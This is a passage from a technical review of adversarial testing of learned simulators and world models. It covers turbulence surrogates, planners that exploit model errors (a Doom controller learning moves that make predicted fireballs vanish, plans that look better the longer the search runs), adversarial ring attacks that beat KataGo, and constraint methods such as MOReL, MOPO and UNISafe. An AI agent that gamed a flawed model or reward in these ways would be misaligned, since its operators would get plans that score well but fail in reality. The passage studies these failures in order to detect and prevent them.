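The search starts from a training state x and takes 30 gradient steps to look for a harmful change δ. Between steps, it projects δ so that δ conserves volume, contains only resolved scales, and is exactly 5% of the size of x, which is about the size of the U-Net's one-step error. Each search uses one of three objectives, where f is the learned simulator and g(x) = f(x) − x is the change it predicts.

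- To find freezing, it minimizes ‖f(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖, so that the prediction almost copies its input.
- To find amplification, it maximizes ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖δ‖, so that a small change in the input greatly alters the predicted motion.
- To find broken physics, it maximizes the prediction's violation of volume conservation, together with the change in total energy over the step.

None of these objectives uses the solver's output. That was a serious weakness in the heat-exchanger search, but it matters less here because Dai and colleagues had already measured the solver's response. They knew that the real flow never stands still and hardly amplifies small changes, so a network that freezes or strongly amplifies them is very likely to be wrong.

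After the search, they ran the solver once from each state found and recorded the next four frames as the target. Several established training methods also disturb the input but keep the future of the undisturbed state as the target. For random noise, this is a fair approximation, because only about 42% of the noise remains after one solver step. For the U-Net's own kind of error, about 94% remains, so the target is wrong by nearly as much as the deviation the network is supposed to handle.

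### From 21 to 721 steps

The final training pool contained 242 states, including 132 from the simulator's own rollouts and 66 from the search. Dai and colleagues made the other 44 by changing training states along the solver's worst direction or along a random direction that the solver strongly damps. They trained in three stages, adding one group at a time and collecting the rollout states again after the first stage.

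The table gives the median number of steps before a rollout blew up, froze or otherwise left the energy range. The enstrophy figures cover roughly steps 130 to 200.

| Training method | Steps to failure | Enstrophy relative to the real flow |
|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction only | 21 | 932 times |
| Random noise added to inputs | 29 | 576 times |
| The network's own one-step output as input | 24 | 1,771 times |
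| Four-step rollouts | 89 | 33 times |
| Denoising after each prediction | 88 | 18 times |
| Off-attractor states with solver labels | 721 | 7.4 times |

Five training runs of the last method gave between 705 and 784 steps. The amount of solver data does not explain the gain, because adding 984 ordinary frames, slightly more than the 968 that the solver computed for the pool, gave only 47 steps.

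A rollout of 721 steps covers about 36 turnover times, but its enstrophy shows that the small eddies are still wrong. The retraining also made the network's response to changes only partly match the solver's. It lowered the worst amplification from 2.86 to 1.01, close to the solver's figure, but the network still multiplies random noise by 1.01 at each step instead of damping it to 0.417 of its size.

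How well the method works also depends on the network design. A Fourier neural operator improved from 17 steps to 35 and still froze. In a second, less turbulent flow, the U-Net improved from 77 steps to 540.

### Moving without blowing up

Dai and colleagues also trained with different combinations of the three groups. In the table, "solver directions" means the 44 states made using the solver.

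| States used in training | Energy left its range at step | Froze at step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | – |
| Search | 76 | – |
| Solver directions | 18 | – |
| Rollouts | 674 | 86 |
| Rollouts and search | 377 | 139 |
| Rollouts and solver directions | 396 | – |
| Search and solver directions | 54 | – |
| All three | 721 | – |
| All three, with longer rollouts | 796 | 635 |

The simulator trained only on its own rollout states kept its energy in range for 674 steps but stopped moving at step 86. An energy test would have ranked it almost level with the full method. A rollout contains only the states that the current network reaches, so it gives no examples of other states on which the network would fail. Rollouts of 64 and 96 steps, longer than the usual limit of 32, brought the freezing back in all five training runs.

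These comparisons give stronger evidence about the rollout states than about the search states. Most rows come from a single training run, and not all the runs started from the same network. Dai and colleagues also trained every combination from the baseline in one stage. The simulator again lasted only 54 steps without the rollout states. It lasted 636 without the search states, longer than any of the five runs with the full pool, which lasted between 173 and 617. Those results show no sign that the search states helped.

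### Larger errors or better training examples

Dai and colleagues tried one search that used the solver, maximizing the true one-step error, but it was less useful than their search combining three objectives. A simulator trained on 66 states from the solver search lasted 45 steps, compared with 76 for one trained on 66 states from the combined search. Sun, however, found that searches using the solver are stronger.

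Part of the explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Sun compared the size of the errors each search found, while Dai and colleagues compared how long a simulator lasted after training on the results. This cannot explain everything, because Sun also trained on the inputs found and reports that closer use of the solver improved the training too.

Sun wanted accurate single predictions that an adversarial search could not easily degrade, while Dai and colleagues wanted long rollouts. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, one-step error did not predict how long a rollout would last, so states chosen for their large one-step error may be poor examples for training a simulator to remain stable.

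Dai and colleagues also tested only a weakened form of Sun's error search. Because their solver does not supply gradients, the search recomputed the solver's answer at every step but treated it as a constant. Without the solver's gradient, Sun's search on Burgers' equation had failed to raise the error.

The difference in results is modest too. From three starting states, the simulator lasted 45, 45 and 70 steps after the error search, and 60, 76 and 86 after the combined one. The amplification and broken-physics objectives each gave a median of 53 steps when used alone, and the freezing objective gave 10, which is worse than no extra training. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a search without the solver can find useful training states with far less computation, but it doesn't show that using the solver's answer makes a search worse.

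### Fragile simulators of two-dimensional flows

In *Adversarial vulnerability of machine-learning surrogates for computational fluid dynamics* (2026), Chen, Cao and Zhang tested U-Nets and Fourier neural operators on three two-dimensional flows. According to Dai and colleagues, the tests found both designs fragile under adversarial changes to their inputs. Chen, Cao and Zhang also considered conventional adversarial training impractical for such simulators, because every changed input needs a new simulation to label it.

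Dai and colleagues avoid most of that computation by running the solver only after the search finishes. Building and labelling their whole pool took about as long as two of the 48 passes through the training data, and the search took most of that time.

Su, Kempe and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noise Injection for Learned Turbulence Simulations*, had earlier used adversarial noise in training, which helped to stabilize rollouts of some two-dimensional turbulence. Models outside fluid dynamics are fragile too. *Scientific AI systems require domain aware robustness validation* reports that small structured changes can destabilize models in five scientific fields, among them climate modelling and quantum chemistry. Finding out whether a simulator will reach the damaging states in ordinary use requires running it, because fragility alone does not show that it will.

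### Widening the search for rollouts

A search confined to realistic flows would have excluded the states on which these simulators fail in use. Any rollout of more than a few steps gives the simulator such states as inputs, yet the strict definition counts an error on them as a spurious failure, because a settled flow could not be in such a state.

The baseline U-Net's predictions fail checks on volume conservation and velocity gradients within the first four steps. A search that discarded every state failing those checks would discard the kind of input that the simulator receives for the rest of the rollout. A generative prior trained on the 1,800 frames would tend to exclude such inputs too, because it would learn to produce states on the attractor.

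Even the search by Dai and colleagues excludes the simulator's raw predictions, which do not conserve volume exactly, so they kept those predictions as inputs in the rollout group. Violating volume conservation seems to do little harm. When they corrected the violation after every step of a baseline rollout, the failure moved only from step 13 to step 14.

The admissible set should therefore depend on how people will use the simulator. If they need one prediction from a measured state, the set can be the states on the attractor, with some allowance for measurement error. If they need a rollout, the set should also include states that the simulator reaches by itself and others at a similar distance from the attractor. Those states differ between simulators. Dai and colleagues took a network already trained on four-step rollouts and trained it on states that the search had found on the baseline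 U-Net. It then lasted only 99 steps. Engineers would need to collect the rollout states and repeat the search each time they retrain the simulator.

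## Planners that steer a model into its errors

A planner can take a learned simulator into unrealistic states faster than drift does, because it compares many predicted futures and keeps the most attractive one. Write J(a) for the true value of a plan a, such as how far a robot would really walk, and Ĵ(a) for the value that the simulator predicts. The planner's problem is

maximize Ĵ(a) = J(a) + e(a) over all plans a,

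where e(a) is the prediction error. A plan can score well because J is large or because e is, and the planner computes only the sum. It therefore works like an adversarial search, except that it needs no reference solver and favours only errors that make a plan look better than it is.

The input to such a prediction is usually realizable, because the robot is in the starting state and its motors can carry out the planned actions. An error on that input is therefore a real failure of the model, however unrealistic the predicted states are.

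### Fireballs that disappeared

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example. In a game based on Doom, the player dodges fireballs and scores one point for each time step survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict the next frame (in compressed form) and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely in the network's simulation of the game.

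In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that put it out. These movements don't have the same effect in the real game. The controller also received the predicting network's internal memory as input, which made the network's faults easier to exploit.

Ha and Schmidhuber responded by raising the "temperature", which sets how random the predictions are.

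| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was almost perfect in the model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. This gap is weaker evidence of exploitation than the extinguished fireballs, which went out because of particular movements. *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same work, explains that at a temperature of 0.10 the predicted monsters never fire, whatever the player does, so any controller would survive without searching for a fault.

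### A reactor and a running robot

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues described planning as an adversarial attack on the planner's own model. One of their examples was a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a network on about half a million steps of its operation, then used gradients to plan 30 hours of valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The plan moved the valves abruptly. The simulated reactor departed from the network's prediction, and its pressure exceeded the limit.

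To fix this, they used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from short stretches of recorded measurements and actions. It changes familiar stretches very little and unfamiliar ones a lot. They subtracted α‖g(x) − x‖² from the predicted reward, where x is a stretch, g(x) is its cleaned version, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the plan reached the new production rate in about ten hours, much faster than the reactor's conventional controllers.

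Boney and colleagues also tested the penalty on a simulated two-legged runner with six joints, using two planners. The cross-entropy method samples many plans, keeps the best few and samples the next batch around them. Its average return rose from 10,955 to 12,967 with the penalty, although individual runs varied by about 3,000. A gradient planner failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it. On a simpler task with one motor, neither planner found model errors to exploit. They conclude that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model.

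They also argue that a planner will not exploit errors in the autoencoder, because such a network learns how the probability of a plan changes and not the probability itself. The argument is weaker for the version they used, which penalizes the size of the autoencoder's correction, because a planner could still find an unfamiliar plan that the autoencoder leaves almost unchanged. The penalty also discouraged exploration, and when they trained with it from the start, performance stopped improving after about ten episodes.

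### Longer searches and worse plans

Planners exploit errors in recent world models as well. Tian and colleagues tested released models that predict features of future camera images. In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a place shown in a goal image. The cross-entropy method samples 300 action sequences in each of 30 iterations and refits its sampling distribution to the best 30. To see how the plans performed as the search continued, the researchers executed the current plan after every iteration on 148 problems.

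The planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance from the goal kept falling. The planner solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. The researchers could compare the failed final plan with an earlier plan that worked in 61 cases, and in all of them the failed plan had the smaller predicted distance.

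They repeated the test for 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The rates for the Wall task partly reflect faulty training data, in which some recorded positions disagree with the images. But on a different task and model, the planner's final plan also failed on 47% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

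A check on whether the predicted states resemble the training data would not have caught these failures. On Wall, all but one of the failed plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image is. Distance from the training data distinguished failed plans from successful ones no better than chance (0.5), scoring 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on a task with a robot arm and a cube. Limiting each action to the range in the data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%, but left it at 16% on the cube task, where only 3% of actions had been out of range. The actions in the cube task were individually ordinary, but the model mispredicted the result of the sequence.

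### Robots trained inside video models

A policy that learns by trial and error inside a model can also exploit the model's errors. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes robot policies trained further in a learned video model. In several baseline runs, the policy partly collapsed into actions that earned a high predicted reward but were poor or nonsensical in reality. *PlayWorld* warns that such a policy can appear to improve in the model while its real success rate falls, and recommends using trials on the real robot to decide when to stop training.

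In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose because the model then predicted that the box would jump into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and used recordings of what happened to correct the model. This is a sensible use of an exploit because the policy had already found an error that mattered for the task.

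Other groups treat the problem as a normal part of training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) attributes it to planners reaching internal states that were rare or absent in the model's training data, and retrains the model on corrected versions of the planner's trajectories. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to stretches of action where the predictions are probably hallucinated. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) uses a planner that adjusts predicted states as well as actions. The planner ignores the gradient through the state inputs, which removes one way it could exploit the model, since tiny changes to those inputs could cause prediction errors.

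*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. The paper proves that, on large enough sets of policies, a model's errors essentially cannot be limited to ties, such as rating two policies equally when one is really better. If the model's ranking differs from the true one at all, it reverses some pair. The result does not show that a planner will choose the worse policy in such a pair, since both might be poor, or that the difference between them would matter. For a relaxed definition of exploitation, the paper also derives a planning horizon within which a model is safe.

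### One plan in 10,000

Suppose that one plan in 10,000 enters a region where the simulator is wrong and predicts a higher reward than any sound plan would earn. If a planner draws n plans independently and executes the one with the best prediction, it will execute a bad one with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Plans compared | Chance of executing a bad plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
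| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

A robot that plans ten times an hour, comparing 10,000 plans each time, would execute about six bad plans an hour. Suppose engineers test the simulator with an adversarial search that discards any state reached by fewer than one random plan in 1,000. The search would never enter the bad region, so it could find a low maximum error even though the simulator leads the planner to choose a bad plan most of the time. To keep the risk from such an untested region below 1% per planning run, the engineers would have to lower the cutoff to about one in a million.

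Real planners do not draw their plans independently, and the true risk can be higher or lower than the table gives. The first 300 samples of the cross-entropy method have only a 3% chance of including a bad plan, but if one is included, it will rank among the best 30 and pull the next batch towards it. If plans near the bad ones also look unusually good, the search can move towards the bad ones even when they are far too rare to hit by chance. It may also settle elsewhere and never find them. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested return the average of their final distribution instead of the best single sample, so one freak candidate does not decide the result.

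Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value also favors plans that the model overestimates, even when its errors are ordinary random ones. Suppose 10,000 plans are equally good and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model will overestimate the chosen plan by about 3.9 on average. If the plans' true values instead follow the same distribution, independently of the errors, the chosen plan will on average look about 5.4 better than the mean but actually be about 2.7 better.

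In that case a longer search still helps, but by less than the model predicts. This does not explain the decline on Wall. Very large errors may have been more common there than very good plans, so that the lowest predicted costs came mostly from errors.

### Unusual positions in Go

In physical systems, it is often hard to tell whether a strange state is impossible or only rare. In the board game Go, a position is realizable if legal moves can lead to it from an empty board. KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, uses a neural network to estimate who is winning and to suggest moves, then searches possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, so it has no learned simulator to exploit, but it relies on a learned estimate of value.

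Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo. The opponent could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, already a superhuman setting, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits.

The opponent wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

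Such large rings are rare in ordinary play, so a search restricted to typical positions would probably have missed the weakness. The positions are still realizable in the strictest sense, because KataGo played half the moves that led to them.

KataGo's developers and Wang's group then tried to remove the weakness. From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. A later version won all 50 test games against the original opponent using only 32 visits per move. After the opponent was trained further, it won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence further and tried two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

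| Defence | New opponent's win rate | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| More training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same, against an opponent trained separately | 81% | 512 |
| A different network design (a vision transformer) | 78% | 65,536 |

All the opponents in the table used some form of the ring attack. The nine rounds of retraining helped, since the separately trained opponent won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 visits. But defending against a known opponent was much easier than defending against the next one. Differences in the ring's size or in the stones inside it, which matter little to a human player, were enough to defeat the retrained networks. Similarly, if a retrained simulator passed a retest on its old failures, that would be weak evidence that it could handle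 similar cases.

### Stones that KataGo would not have played

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, directly altered positions from recorded games by adding one or two "meaningless" stones that should not affect the result. A stronger program, using 800 simulations per move, checked that each player's chance of winning stayed about the same. With two stones added, KataGo using 50 simulations chose a losing move in 58% of one set of games. Amateur players confirmed that 90% of the mistakes they examined were obvious.

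Wang and colleagues object that these inputs are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and the altered history implies that KataGo had just played a seemingly poor move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win.

Both groups have a point, because the answer depends on who controls the moves. The extra stones are legal moves, so two cooperating players could produce the position. If KataGo is one of the players, it might never make its share of those moves. But people also use KataGo to analyse other players' games, where any legal position can be an ordinary input. Similarly, a state that a robot's present policy would never reach may become reachable when another policy or a person takes control.

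Lan and colleagues question the realism of the first opponent that Wang's group trained. That opponent won under a computer Go scoring rule by tricking KataGo into passing too early. They argue that players would normally remove the dead stones before applying this rule, and the opponent would then lose. The ring attack does not depend on this trick.

### Searching over actions from an allowed start

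An adversarial search can choose actions instead of states to guarantee that every state is reachable. It starts from an allowed state and selects actions within the actuators' limits, and the reference solver computes the resulting states. At each step, the search compares the learned simulator's prediction with the solver's answer. Every input it tests is a state the solver has reached, so it needs no separate realizability check. To include the states the simulator drifts into when it runs on its own predictions, the search can also run the simulator through a full rollout with the same actions and compare its final state with the solver's.

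Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained networks on lists of chess moves, then searched for legal games after which a network would reply with an illegal move. The search could make only moves allowed by the true rules of chess. On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, the best search forced an illegal move in 97% of games, compared with 67% for random legal moves.

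Moves that the network considered unlikely forced an error in only 52% of games, fewer than random moves did, so rarity alone was a poor guide to error. But unusual starting positions made errors easier to force. For a network trained on 16 million human games, the best search succeeded about 38% of the time from familiar openings and 86% of the time after 60 random legal moves. A limit on likelihood would have excluded the positions reached by random moves and made the network look much safer.

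Adaptive stress testing applies this kind of search to systems such as aircraft and cars. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E,

where P is the probability of a sequence of states and actions, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. The "actions" here are usually disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the movements of a pedestrian. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method to find the most likely near-collisions involving prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also searched for encounters in which the new system failed but an older one did not. To test a learned simulator, E could be the set of states where its error exceeds a limit.

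The main drawback is the number of possible sequences. Suppose the pendulum from the earlier example starts at rest, hanging straight down, with a 2 newton-metre motor and a speed limit of 8 rad/s. To pass the bottom at full speed, the bob needs 32 joules. The motor must therefore push it through at least 16 radians, which takes at least two seconds, or 40 frames. If the search can choose full torque in either direction or no torque at each frame, there are 3⁴⁰ (about 10¹⁹) possible sequences. A search that set the two frames directly could try the same pair immediately.

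Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning to guide the search through these sequences, but this cannot prove that no failure exists. The solver also has to compute every step. If the solver is slow, starting from many recorded states and searching only a few steps ahead would reduce the work, but it could miss states that take longer to reach.

### When the learned model decides what is reachable

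If a learned model replaces the solver in this search, the search no longer guarantees that the states it finds are reachable. In the formula for adaptive stress testing, both the next state and its probability come from the simulator. If that simulator is a network, a state counts as "reachable" whenever the network predicts it, even if the physical system cannot reach it.

A learned model can make impossible states appear reachable. In the humanoid robot's model, an allowed hand movement leads to a state in which the robot is holding the box, even though it never picked it up. If a search continued from that state, the failures it found could all be spurious, even if every action was valid.

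The model can also omit states that are reachable in the real environment. In Ha and Schmidhuber's game, the monsters in the model's predictions never fire at a temperature of 0.10, so a search for ways to die inside those predictions would find few or no deaths. Yet the controller trained at that temperature survived for only 193 steps on average in the real game.

As with molecules, rerunning the result in the solver exposes the first kind of mistake but not the second. Balogh and Jelasity avoided both in chess because they had the exact rules.

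### The case for a likelihood limit

There are good reasons to restrict a search to likely states. Most rare states never occur in use, and labelling them is slow. At 45 minutes per solver run, 10,000 states of the heat exchanger would take about ten months on one machine. Lee and colleagues add that a search can almost always find some way to cause a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane too late for anyone to avoid it. Without some measure of likelihood, engineers could use most of their computation on events that will never happen.

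The argument is sound for gusts of wind and other disturbances that do not depend on the simulator's errors, because their past frequency is a reasonable guide to their future frequency. Past frequency predicts a planner's actions poorly, because selecting among many plans can make a rare error common. In the earlier example, comparing 10,000 plans raised the frequency of the bad plan from 0.01% to 63%. The relevant likelihood is how often a state occurs among the plans that the planner executes, which cannot be estimated from data recorded before anyone used the planner.

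Engineers can estimate that likelihood with few labels by running the planner on typical tasks and checking only the plan it chooses, which takes one solver rollout per task instead of 10,000. A failure that occurs in 63% of runs would almost certainly appear within a few tasks, but a test of 50 tasks has about a 61% chance of missing one that occurs in 1% of runs. Rarer failures therefore call for a directed search. Lengthening the planner's search can change which plan it chooses, so it calls for a new test, as retraining the simulator does.

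A single search can penalize improbable wind or sensor noise without penalizing any planner action within the motors' limits. Where an opponent is trying to make the system fail, as in Go, the search should not penalize the opponent's moves either.

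## Confining the planner to the states that were tested

A failure outside the admissible set A does no harm if the planner never takes the system there. Engineers can therefore address missed failures by applying the search's restriction to the planner as well. If they searched a walking robot's simulator only at speeds up to 1 m/s, they would also reject any plan that makes the robot walk faster.

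### How far a confined plan can be trusted

Suppose A contains state-action pairs. The predicted outcome of a plan is trustworthy, up to an error that accumulates over the plan, if three conditions hold.

- The simulator's error over one step is at most ε for every pair in A.
- Every state that the real system passes through, paired with the action taken there, lies in A.
- When the simulator takes one step from two different states with the same action, the difference between them grows by a factor of at most L.

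Let dₜ be the distance between the real and predicted states after t steps, with d₀ = 0. In the next step, the simulator multiplies the existing difference by at most L and adds an error of at most ε, so dₜ₊₁ ≤ L dₜ + ε. After n steps,

dₙ ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

In the earlier example, a verifier showed that a simulated drone stays at least 30 cm from a wall. If the one-step error is at most 1 cm, the bound gives the following.

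| L | Error bound after 10 steps | After 20 steps | Steps for which the bound stays below 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 8.8 cm | Any number |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 20 cm | 29 |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 57 cm | 14 |
| 1.5 | 113 cm | 66 m | 6 |

The second condition concerns the real states, but the planner has only the predicted ones. It can ensure the condition by rejecting any plan whose predicted state comes closer to the edge of A than the error bound at that step. Alternatively, it can check only that the predicted states lie in A, provided L limits how fast differences grow in the real system instead of the simulator. For turbulence, the second method could give a much smaller bound, because the worst growth Dai and colleagues found was far smaller in the solver than in the network.

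The first condition requires an upper limit on the error, but a search gives only a lower limit on the maximum error. Solvers such as Z3 can prove an upper limit for very small networks. For larger ones, ε is usually an estimate, and the guarantee may not hold if the search missed a larger error.

Limiting the worst error also limits the harm from the planner's tendency to choose overestimated plans. Suppose the predicted value of every allowed plan is within Δ of its true value. The planner can then overestimate its chosen plan by at most Δ and underestimate the best allowed plan by at most Δ, so its choice is at most 2Δ worse than the best, however many plans it compares.

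### Ending or penalizing unfamiliar plans

In 2020, two groups built such restrictions into offline reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns its policy from a fixed set of recordings, without new trials. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the simulator's probabilities for the next state are guaranteed to be within α of the true ones. When a simulated plan reaches an unknown pair, the simulator moves it to an artificial state called HALT, where it receives a penalty at every later step.

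They proved that a policy's value in this altered simulator can exceed its real value by at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors in the starting states. R is the largest reward per step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, every policy's value lies between −100 and 100. An α of 0.001 then allows an overestimate of up to 19.8, and an α of 0.01 allows up to 198, almost the whole range.

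The restriction causes a loss if the best real policy passes through unknown pairs. In the same example, the loss could be as large as 73 if that policy first reaches an unknown pair at step 100, but at most 1.3 if it first does so at step 500.

Nobody can guarantee α for a real network, so Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and called a state-action pair unknown when the networks' predictions differed by more than a threshold. They tested the method on four simulated robots that hopped, ran or walked. Without HALT, the policy improved at first, but on three of them it could quickly get worse after a few hundred rounds of optimization. With HALT, the policy improved steadily, and its value in the altered simulator never greatly exceeded its real value.

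*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts λu from the reward at each step, where u estimates the simulator's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy can then cross an unfamiliar region briefly and return, which HALT forbids. If u is never smaller than the true error, the resulting policy's total reward is at least that of any other policy minus twice the total penalty the other policy would incur. The u used in practice, the largest spread predicted by any network in an ensemble, is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

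Kidambi and colleagues compared published scores for the two methods on 12 standard datasets. MOReL scored higher on all eight datasets for the hopping and walking robots, and MOPO scored higher on all four for the running robot. The methods also differ in how they optimize the policy, so we can't tell from the scores whether a hard stop is better than a penalty. Both approaches have successors. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to real robots, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated rollouts when they enter unsupported regions.

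### Familiar states that lead to a trap

A familiar state may lead only to unfamiliar ones. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that starts at 0 on a line of whole numbers and earns more for moving right. Suppose it plans ten steps ahead. The data contain equal numbers of moves right from each position from 0 to 9 and moves left from each position from 0 to −9. At −10 the recorded agent always stayed put, while at 10 its actions were spread over 1,000 different moves.

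A ten-step plan to the right uses only common pairs, so a limit on rarity allows it. But once the agent has left 0, the data contain only further moves right, so it must continue to 10, where each action is 1,000 times rarer than the earlier ones. If it goes left from 0 instead, it can stay at −10 forever with a common action. A longer plan would reveal this trap, but another could lie just beyond any fixed planning horizon.

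A Lyapunov density model looks past the horizon by giving each pair the score

G(x₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(xₜ, aₜ) ],

where P is the density of the data. The score shows how rare the rarest pair on the way would be if the agent steered as well as possible. From any pair with a score below some limit, there is always a next action that keeps the score below that limit, so the system can remain among familiar pairs indefinitely.

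For any admissible set A, the planner should likewise avoid the parts from which the system would eventually have to leave A. How much of A remains depends on the data. Kang and colleagues considered a system that spirals outwards unless something controls it. The system could stay in only a very small part of the region containing the most common pairs when the data came from random actions centred on zero, but in most of that region when the data came from a stabilizing controller.

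They then learned G from data and used it to limit planners for a hopping robot, a lunar lander and the blood glucose of a simulated patient. With each method at its best threshold, this worked better on every task than limiting density or ensemble disagreement. The hopper fell over when the limit was loose and stood still when it was very tight. The guarantee of staying in familiar states holds for an exact G, but for a learned G that discounts later steps, it weakens over time.

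### Uncertainty as a kind of failure

A safety filter checks each action that a planner or human operator proposes. If the action would lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable or nearly so, the filter replaces it with one from a fallback policy. For a robot that relies on cameras, the filter often works on a world model's latent state, a compressed description of the images.

The safety filter can miss dangers that were absent from the world model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained without data on a car entering one forbidden zone. When the simulated car entered that zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

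Their filter, UNISafe, therefore treats high uncertainty as another failure to avoid. It gives each step the safety margin

min{ ℓ(z), κ(c − u) },

where ℓ(z) is negative if latent state z is a known failure, u is the disagreement of an ensemble, c is a threshold and κ is a positive scale. The margin is negative if either kind of failure occurs. The researchers trained the fallback policy to keep the margin positive over the whole future, so like a Lyapunov density model it accounts for where a state leads.

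They set the threshold c so that, with a chosen probability, nearly all steps of a new recording from familiar conditions fall below it. This limits false alarms in those conditions, but not how often a dangerous, unfamiliar step falls below the threshold.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

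| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with random variation counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but a fifth of attempts still failed. On a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. Fewer failed with UNISafe than with only the filter for known failures.

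### When the score of familiarity is wrong

All these methods use a score to decide which states count as familiar, and the planner can exploit errors in that score. If a state is wrongly scored as familiar and its predicted reward is too high, the planner will tend to choose it. Learned likelihoods can be wrong in this way, as they were with house numbers, and on the Wall task nearly all the failed plans ended in states that looked familiar. *Back on Track* (2026), which keeps a robot planner's proposals close to recorded patterns of action, notes that this reduces exploitation of the world model but does not eliminate it.

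Uncertainty can even fall while the error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a common world-model design on four simulated control tasks, using 50-step rollouts and ensembles of five networks. It found evidence that rollouts from unfamiliar states drifted back to familiar parts of the latent space, the reverse of what the turbulence simulators did. The networks' predictions then agreed with one another, although the predicted state was far from the real one. Where the familiar region also had high reward, the model overestimated the return. By contrast, in a model of a similar robot that used joint positions and speeds instead of images, uncertainty rose with the error.

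One reply is to define A for the search with the same score and threshold that limit the planner. Every state that the score wrongly accepts then lies in A, where the search can find it. The search can look for the low-uncertainty pairs with the largest true error, which would mislead a confined planner.

This works only for errors that the reference solver can reveal. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe on a simulated car that crossed a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement was about the same inside the patch as outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. No search could have found this failure if the reference solver also lacked the slippery patch.

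Cao and Bansal instead measure the error while the robot is moving. After each step, they compare the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new camera image. They use the recent errors to choose a radius that should cover about 80% of them, then take the lowest safety value they find among the latent states within that radius of the next prediction. The filter intervenes earlier as errors grow. In the slippery patch, it steered the car away in time.

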